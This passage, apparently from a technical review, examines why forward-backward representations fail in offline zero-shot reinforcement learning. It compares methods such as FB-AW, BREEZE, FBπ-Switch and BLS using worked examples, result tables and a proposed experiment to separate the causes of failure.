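Other zero-shot methods have since adopted forms of imitation. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, train a model to predict its own internal representation of future states, and obtain policies from those predictions much as FB does. For OGBench, a benchmark of goal-reaching tasks whose datasets cover few behaviours, they regularise the policy towards the recorded behaviour, based on work by Park and colleagues. In flow Q-learning, a method that Park and colleagues published in 2025, a flow model first learns to turn random noise into actions like those in the data. The actor receives the same noise and minimises

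−Q(s, a) + α ‖a − a_flow‖²

where a is the actor's action and a_flow is the flow model's. Suppose that Q rises by 2 for each unit of movement along one direction. The actor then moves 1/α units away from the flow model's action, which is 1 unit at α = 1 and 0.1 at α = 10. Unlike advantage weighting, this penalty still lets the actor follow an extrapolated slope, but it limits how far. If the flow model imitates all recorded actions equally, the penalty also pulls every task towards the same mixture of behaviour.

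Bagatella and colleagues include no version without this regularisation in their main results, so its contribution is unknown. The closest evidence is their remark that fine-tuning on OGBench required strong regularisation of this kind. In the zero-shot tests on OGBench, FB had an average success rate of 39% and TD-JEPA 38%. Without a separate network to encode the state, FB's rate was only 19%. Adding that network therefore roughly doubled FB's success on data where one would expect unsupported actions to be the main problem.

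A method from 2026 goes further and removes actions from the representation altogether. In *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, F depends only on the state and the task vector, and the method, FBπ-Switch, trains F by expectile regression on recorded transitions. No target contains a policy action, so no unsupported action can corrupt it. The policy then imitates each recorded action with a weight proportional to

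exp( β ( F(s′, z)ᵀz − F(s, z)ᵀz ) )

where β is an inverse temperature. An action gets more weight if it led to a state with a higher value. The full method adds a second policy that chooses subgoals on the way to distant goals.

The paper tests FBπ-Switch in OGBench's AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. Bagatella and colleagues tested FB on the same kind of data, which allows a rough comparison.

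| Method | Medium maze, success rate | Large maze, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FB, in the FBπ-Switch paper | 47% | 21% |
| FB without a state encoder, in Bagatella and colleagues | 45% | 20% |
| FB with a deep state encoder, in Bagatella and colleagues | 73% | 37% |
| FBπ-Switch without subgoals | 70% | 37% |
| FBπ-Switch | 87% | 66% |

FBπ-Switch without subgoals clearly beat FB when both were tested in the same experiment. But FB with a deeper network did just as well in the other experiment, so the direct comparison does not prove that FB needs in-sample targets to reach these success rates. The benefits of in-sample targets and a deeper network may also be related, since a better network may extrapolate more accurately.

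Training on transitions without actions can overestimate values when outcomes are random. Suppose a state has only one recorded action, which leads half the time to a value of 10 and half the time to 0. The state's true value is 5 before discounting, but expectile regression at τ = 0.99 gives 9.9 because it treats the lucky outcome as if the agent could choose it. BREEZE largely avoids this error by fitting V to F(s, a, z)ᵀz, which already averages over the action's possible outcomes.

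### What each method requires

The methods differ in whether the policy's own actions enter the targets and in how much they add to FB.

| Method | How the policy learns | Next actions in the measure targets | Additional choices | Compared directly with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC-FB | follows the slope of Fᵀz | from the policy | conservative budget | vanilla FB, CQL, BREEZE |
| FB-AW | weighted imitation | from the policy | temperature, number of candidates | vanilla FB |
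| BREEZE | weighted imitation | mostly from the policy | τ, temperature, diffusion steps, number of candidates, share of recorded next actions | vanilla FB, VC-FB, MC-FB, HILP |
| FBπ-Switch | weighted imitation | none | τ, temperature | vanilla FB |

Imitation, like a penalty, needs tuning, and FB-AW's temperature is as hard to choose without test returns as VC-FB's budget. The policy copies mediocre behaviour if the imitation is too strict, and learns mostly from a few transitions with overestimated values if it is too selective. All four methods can also misjudge recorded actions, since B may represent a task poorly or the dataset may contain too few transitions to estimate those actions' consequences.

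At test time, BREEZE samples 64 candidate actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value, which brings back some of vanilla FB's bias towards overestimated actions. The errors in these estimates should be smaller, however, because the candidates come from a model of the recorded actions.

### Does staying near the data limit new tasks?

A policy that imitates single actions can still produce trajectories that aren't in the dataset, for example by following one recorded trajectory to a junction and then continuing along another. In the maze without leftward tilts, the recorded actions were enough to reach both goals. Imitation rules out only tasks that require actions missing from the dataset, though it can also make rare actions hard to learn.

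Suppose that in some state 95% of the recorded actions move a robot forwards and 5% move it backwards, and the task is to walk backwards. Under BREEZE's formula with α = 0.05, the policy is more likely to step backwards than forwards only if stepping backwards is worth at least log(19)/0.05 ≈ 59 units more than stepping forwards. Sampling 64 candidate actions helps because, even if the policy steps backwards only 5% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one candidate is a backward step, and the agent will take it if F ranks it highest.

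FB-AW's results on MOOD test this directly, because agents collected the data while learning the standard tasks but not the new ones. FB-AW beat vanilla FB on the new tasks for all four robots. Cetin and colleagues' ablation shows that imitation was only part of the reason. FB-AW also averages the two predicted measures in its targets and uses fully separate forward networks. The ablation tests these changes with and without advantage weighting. The scores below are normalised and averaged over the four robots.

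| Tasks | Vanilla FB | Network changes only | Advantage weighting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| New | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

On the standard tasks, advantage weighting alone provided most of the improvement. On the new tasks, the network changes helped almost as much as advantage weighting, and slightly more for Cheetah, Quadruped and Walker. For Humanoid, the network changes did nothing without advantage weighting. Imitation seems to help most when the data contains skilled attempts at the task, but it did not prevent the policy from learning other tasks.

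FB-AW did worse than vanilla FB on some individual tasks. When Cheetah had to stand upright on its back leg, a task that no agent had practised, vanilla FB scored 732 on MOOD and FB-AW scored 419. Vanilla FB's score varied by about 250 points between seeds, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But on Cheetah's headstand, another unpractised task, FB-AW scored 850 and vanilla FB scored 560.

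## How much of the failure is really due to unsupported actions?

Unsupported actions are the best explanation for FB's collapse on narrow data such as Walker2D's, but nobody has measured how much of its failure they cause elsewhere. The maze experiment without leftward tilts came close to isolating their effect. Most other experiments do not, because methods that improve FB usually change several things at once, and some of FB's errors can occur even when the data covers every action. Researchers have also blamed badly scaled predictions, weak networks, the factorisation itself, the training tasks, and the way the agent computes its task vector at test time.

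### Negative and enormous measures

Vanilla FB's predicted measures include impossible negative values and enormous ones, and MC-FB only partly corrects them. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* attributes these errors to unsupported actions, but also to the difficulty of modelling the policies for all tasks at once and to the main FB loss, which it says constrains the scale of F and B too weakly.

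The recursion for M shows why scale is hard to learn. If every prediction is too high by 100, the bootstrapped target is too high by 98, so fitting the target removes only 2% of the error. But this alone should not leave large errors after a million steps. If the networks fitted their targets exactly and the target networks moved 1% of the way towards the trained networks at each step, the error would halve about every 3,500 steps. Something must keep adding errors, and unsupported actions are an obvious candidate.

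A small d is another cause of failure. Suppose a robot moves between four rooms arranged in a ring. At each step it stays in its room with probability 99%, and otherwise moves to either neighbouring room with equal probability. Factorising this policy's successor measure exactly requires d = 4. The table shows the best approximation with d = 3, if all rooms appear equally often in the data.

| Room | True discounted time | Best approximation with d = 3 |
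|---|---|---|
| Starting room | 35.3 | 29.1 |
| Each neighbouring room | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Opposite room | 2.1 | −4.1 |

The total is 50 in both columns, and no data is missing, but one prediction is negative. The FB loss allows negative predictions. Zheng and colleagues show that the loss is a form of least-squares regression, which works just as well with them.

A very large positive prediction may be correct, because FᵀB measures the time spent in a state relative to how common that state is in the data. If the agent spends all 50 units of time in states that make up a thousandth of the data, the correct value there is 50,000. A fairer test of scale would be to check whether each action's predictions average 50 over the data.

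Implausible measures do not always lead to bad behaviour. On the full RND data for Walker, MC-FB scored 659 and vanilla FB 661, although MC-FB's measures looked better. The policy depends only on which action has the highest Fᵀz, so an error shared by all actions does not change the policy. BREEZE scored 693, and its measures mostly fell in a reasonable range. But BREEZE changes the networks, the policy and the value targets together, so its plots cannot show which change corrected the scale of the measures.

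### More expressive networks and task vectors

In vanilla FB, one part of the forward network encodes the state and action, another encodes the state and task, and plain layers then combine the two encodings. BREEZE combines them with attention and uses a transformer for B. Giving vanilla FB these networks clearly raised the best score it reached during training, while giving it larger plain networks did not. Putting the plain networks back into BREEZE lowered its score on all six datasets tested, by 23 to 47 points on Walker and Quadruped and from 132 to 82 on Jaco with APS data.

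Cetin and colleagues made a different part of FB more expressive. In vanilla FB, each of the d numbers in the task vector measures how strongly the reward correlates with one fixed feature. Autoregressive features let the later numbers depend on the earlier ones. Cetin and colleagues split B into four or eight blocks, and the agent computes

z₁ = E[ r(s) B₁(s) ], then z₂ = E[ r(s) B₂(s, z₁) ], and so on.

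If z₁ indicates that the reward lies in the top-left corner of a maze, B₂ can switch to features that describe that corner in detail. Vanilla FB can only turn rewards into task vectors linearly. In a finite environment, two blocks are enough to approximate any continuous encoding that maps an all-zero reward to the zero task vector.

The practical gains were much smaller than the theoretical ones. The MOOD rows below are averages over the four robots.

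| Test | FB-AW | With 4 blocks | With 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaco, RND data, d = 64 | 47 | 57 | 61 |
| Jaco, RND data, d = 128 | 72 | 83 | 72 |
| Jaco, RND data, d = 256 | 50 | 83 | 81 |
| MOOD data, standard tasks | 751 | 748 | 744 |
| MOOD data, new tasks | 561 | 603 | 587 |

Autoregressive features helped most on Jaco, where the arm has to reach a precise position. On the new MOOD tasks, four blocks raised the average by 7%. When Cetin and colleagues added the features to vanilla FB on RND data, the score fell in five of six groups of locomotion tasks. They conclude that expressiveness may not be the main limit in these environments, possibly because of poor exploration in the data or the simplicity of the environments. Autoregressive features also require a single task vector for each training batch, which makes training noisier, but in a separate test this hurt FB-AW only slightly.

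The two findings do not conflict, because an agent can encode a task perfectly and still fail if F is wrong. Autoregressive features let z distinguish more tasks, while BREEZE's networks may predict the consequences of actions more accurately for the tasks that z already distinguishes.

The benefit of attention is not evidence against unsupported actions as a cause either, because a better network might extrapolate to them more accurately. Comparing the networks' errors on recorded and unsupported actions would show whether it does, but the published comparison of architectures measures returns instead.

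### Does an accurate factorisation exist?

Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact factorisation of a finite environment needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. The successor measures of a single policy form a square matrix with a row and a column for each pair, and this matrix is always invertible. The product of F and B has rank at most d, so it cannot equal this matrix if d is smaller than the number of pairs. The three-state environment would need d = 9. The exact solution with d = 3 is possible because it predicts only states, whereas Zheng and colleagues also let rewards depend on the action. With continuous states and actions, no finite d is enough.

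They also prove that with a smaller d, FB's error in the optimal Q-values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. In the ring of rooms, if the reward alternates between 1 and −1 from room to room, the approximation with d = 3 drops exactly this pattern, so the task vector and every predicted value are zero. The true value for a robot that starts in a room with reward 1 is 24.7. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 raises the error to 24,700.

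The theorem therefore shows that FB cannot detect some rewards, but not that anyone is likely to use them. Typical test tasks reward a posture, a speed or a region, and these rewards vary more smoothly than the alternating pattern. Increasing d also made little difference on Jaco, where vanilla FB scored 31, 33 and 30 at d = 64, 128 and 256, which suggests that a small d is not the main problem.

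Convergence is a separate problem. For a fixed policy, each backup brings any two estimates of M closer together by a factor of γ, so repeated backups converge to a single estimate. Zheng and colleagues prove that FB's backup lacks this property, because changing F also changes the policy. In the three-state environment, suppose a₁ and a₂ look almost equally good for some task. A tiny change in F can switch the policy from one to the other, which moves 49 units of time from s₁ to s₂ in the target for a₀. Ordinary Q-learning avoids such jumps because it backs up only the highest value, which hardly changes when two nearly equal actions swap places. The usual convergence proof relies on the property that FB's backup lacks, but FB training might converge without it, and Zheng and colleagues leave that question open.

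They then trained FB on the three-state environment for 100,000 gradient steps, using exact successor measures in place of bootstrapped targets. The error in the predicted ratio M/ρ levelled off at about 0.04, and the learned policies still differed slightly from the optimal ones, with a KL divergence of 0.01. Unsupported actions can hardly have caused this, because the targets contained no extrapolated predictions, so FB seems to have a separate optimisation problem. But a divergence of 0.01 is too small to explain a near-zero score on a robot.

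One-step FB learns F only for the policy that collected the data, so F no longer depends on a changing policy. The method's errors in the same environment fell below about 10⁻⁷ within 40,000 steps. On robots, its large gains over FB were on Quadruped and Cheetah. In the six OGBench domains, the two methods differed by at most 5 percentage points.

The Quadruped result does not show that the changing policy caused the failure, because one-step FB also removes unsupported actions from the targets by taking every next action from the dataset. Training F for a fixed policy whose actions are missing from the data would help to separate the two explanations, because the targets would be stable but would still use unsupported actions.

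### Training on the wrong tasks

Another possible cause is that random training tasks barely distinguish good policies from bad ones. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* argues that the robot's physics confines each policy's discounted total of state features to a small part of the feature space. A random task vector z is nearly perpendicular to that part, and the expected variance of returns across policies tends to zero as the feature dimension d grows.

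That limit depends on z having length 1. FB scales z to length √d, which multiplies the variance by d, so the variance need not vanish. But a longer z also magnifies the errors in F, so the ratio between real differences and errors stays the same.

In the earlier example, d = 50 and behaviours vary in only five directions. The expected variance of returns is 0.1 for a random z of length 1, and 1.0 for a z of the same length along one of the five directions. If errors in F add a variance of 0.1 in every direction, they account for half of the total variance for the random z but only 9% for the z along one of the five directions.

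This could make unsupported actions more harmful. When the real differences between actions are small, errors largely determine which action looks best, and the errors are usually largest for unsupported actions. So bad training tasks and unsupported actions may be partly the same problem.

The 20% average gain from taking task vectors from recorded behaviour fits either explanation. Policies differ more clearly on such tasks, and good actions for them are also more likely to be in the data. The paper treats uniform sampling as standard practice, but FB usually takes half of its task vectors from dataset states. The gain over ordinary FB training could therefore be smaller.

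### Choosing the wrong policy at test time

Even a well-trained model can fail if the agent picks the wrong z. When the average of BBᵀ is the identity matrix, FB's rule for choosing z is the same as least squares, so it finds the z for which B(s)ᵀz best matches the rewards on average. Tu, Chiang and colleagues point out in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) that a good average fit can still rank states in the wrong order. The following example has two features and three kinds of state.

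| State | Share of data | Features | Reward | Least-squares fit | Fit with z = (0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Empty | 9% | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Goal | 1% | (0.3, 1) | 1 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Least squares ranks the goal below the ordinary states because the goal is rare and shares a feature with the more common empty states. An agent that maximised the fitted reward would avoid the goal. The fit in the last column ranks the goal first, and its mean squared error is only slightly higher (0.0091 against 0.0079).

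Tu and colleagues bound the return that such mistakes can cost. Let r̂ be the fitted reward, and let M and M̂ be the successor measures of the best policies for r and r̂. The loss is

Σ (M − M̂) r = Σ (M − M̂)(r − r̂) + Σ (M − M̂) r̂

The last sum cannot be positive, because the second policy is optimal for r̂. The loss is therefore at most the largest error in the fitted reward times the total difference between M and M̂, so an inaccurate reward causes no loss if it leads to the same behaviour.

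Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares z. It labels states as high-reward (G) or low-reward (N) using a threshold, and adjusts z by gradient descent to minimise

log Σ_G exp(−B(s)ᵀz) + log Σ_N exp(B(s)ᵀz) + λ E[ (B(s)ᵀz − B(s)ᵀz_LS)² ]

The first two terms push the lowest fitted rewards in G up and the highest ones in N down. The third keeps the fit close to least squares. With FB on OGBench's AntMaze "navigate" datasets, BLS raised the success rate from 78% to 89% in the medium maze and from 52% to 64% in the large one. On the "stitch" datasets, the rate rose from 70% to 80% in the medium maze but fell from 52% to 46% in the large one.

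BLS leaves F, B and the policy network unchanged, so these gains show that the trained models already contained better policies than the ones least squares selected. Some of the apparent training failure is therefore due to poor policy selection.

A bad z can also lead the agent outside the data, as *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* points out. Its method, ZOL, searches for a z with a high estimated return, calculated only from recorded states and actions. It weights each recorded reward by how much more often π_z would visit that point than the data does:

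weight ≈ (1−γ) E[F(s₀, a₀, z)]ᵀB

where s₀ is a starting state and a₀ is the policy's action there. ZOL has to force these weights to be positive, because FᵀB can be negative. It also penalises weights far from 1 and task vectors far from the initial one. But a₀ may itself be unsupported, so the weights can contain the same errors that the method is meant to avoid.

### Why does vanilla FB score 3 in one paper and 49 in another?

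Jeen et al. and Cetin et al. both trained vanilla FB on D4RL's HalfCheetah and Walker2D data. Their results were very different on one robot and similar on the other.

| Dataset | Jeen and colleagues | Cetin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 3 | 49 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 7 | 31 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 3 | 92 |
| Walker2D medium | 7 | 0.5 |
| Walker2D medium-replay | 12 | 10 |
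| Walker2D medium-expert | 3 | 0.3 |

The same actions are missing from the data in both experiments, so missing actions alone cannot explain the score of 3. Random variation is also unlikely to explain it, since the score of 49 varied by only about 2 points between seeds.

Part of the gap could come from how the two forward networks are combined. Cetin and colleagues call their vanilla FB the classical implementation, but the algorithm in their appendix averages the two predicted measures instead of taking the smaller one. Taking the smaller measure makes bad consequences look less likely, which is especially risky on HalfCheetah, where moving backwards has a negative reward.

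Cetin and colleagues' results show how much such details can matter. On MOOD data, their vanilla FB scored 985 at walking with Cheetah in the main experiment. In the ablation, it scored only 276, or 500 with the changes to the forward networks. The main experiment also used d = 64 instead of 50, but that change seems too small to explain the remaining difference.

They also tuned some settings separately for each D4RL environment. In their other experiments, they estimated z from 100,000 reward-labelled states, ten times the maximum that Jeen and colleagues used. A better estimate of z could help on D4RL too. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time on HalfCheetah.

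Walker2D can fall over, which ends the episode, while HalfCheetah keeps running after a mistake. A single bad action therefore loses much more reward on Walker2D. Hopper can fall too, and Cetin and colleagues' vanilla FB scored only 1, 16 and 2 on its three datasets.

On Walker2D's medium data, both papers' methods for addressing unsupported actions raised the score substantially, from 7 to 42 with VC-FB and from 0.5 to 81 with FB-AW. Unsupported actions are therefore a convincing explanation for the failure on Walker2D. On HalfCheetah's medium data, VC-FB gained 36 points over a baseline of 3, while FB-AW gained 11 over a baseline of 49, so much of VC-FB's gain may only make up for a weak implementation of the baseline.

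Still, the implementation may matter because of unsupported actions. Two fully separate networks tend to give more divergent value estimates for these actions than two that share most of their layers, so taking the smaller estimate in the actor's loss discourages the actions more strongly.

The problem also occurs outside D4RL. On the "navigate" data for OGBench's large AntMaze, FB succeeded 25% of the time in Zheng and colleagues' tests and 52% of the time in Tu and colleagues' tests.

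### An experiment that would separate the causes

A clean test would use the same implementation, networks, d, task sampling and test-time task vectors in every run. Each model would have two actors, one to supply the next actions in the targets and one to act at deployment. Each actor could either choose any action or be restricted to actions that are likely under a model of the data. Comparing the four combinations would show how much of the loss comes from corrupted targets and how much from bad choices at deployment.

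The researchers would also measure how far each action chosen at deployment is from the data, and compare its predicted value with the return that follows. If unsupported actions are the main cause of the failure, overestimation should grow with distance from the data, and restricting the actors should reduce both the distance and the overestimation. If the restricted agents stay close to the data and still perform badly, something else is causing the failure.

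A simulator would allow a more direct test. At intervals during training, researchers could reset the simulator to recorded states, try the actions that the current policies prefer there, and add the outcomes to the dataset. A control run would add the same number of transitions from the same states, but with actions like those already recorded. If the first run improved much more than the control, missing actions would be the likely cause of the failure. Researchers could then change the networks and the task sampling one at a time on the enlarged dataset. They could also search for the best z using simulated returns to see how much return is lost in task inference.

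Such an experiment would need far more runs than usual, because vanilla FB's scores can have a standard deviation of 300 points across seeds. With that much variation, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 190 points with five seeds per version, and 71 points with 36.
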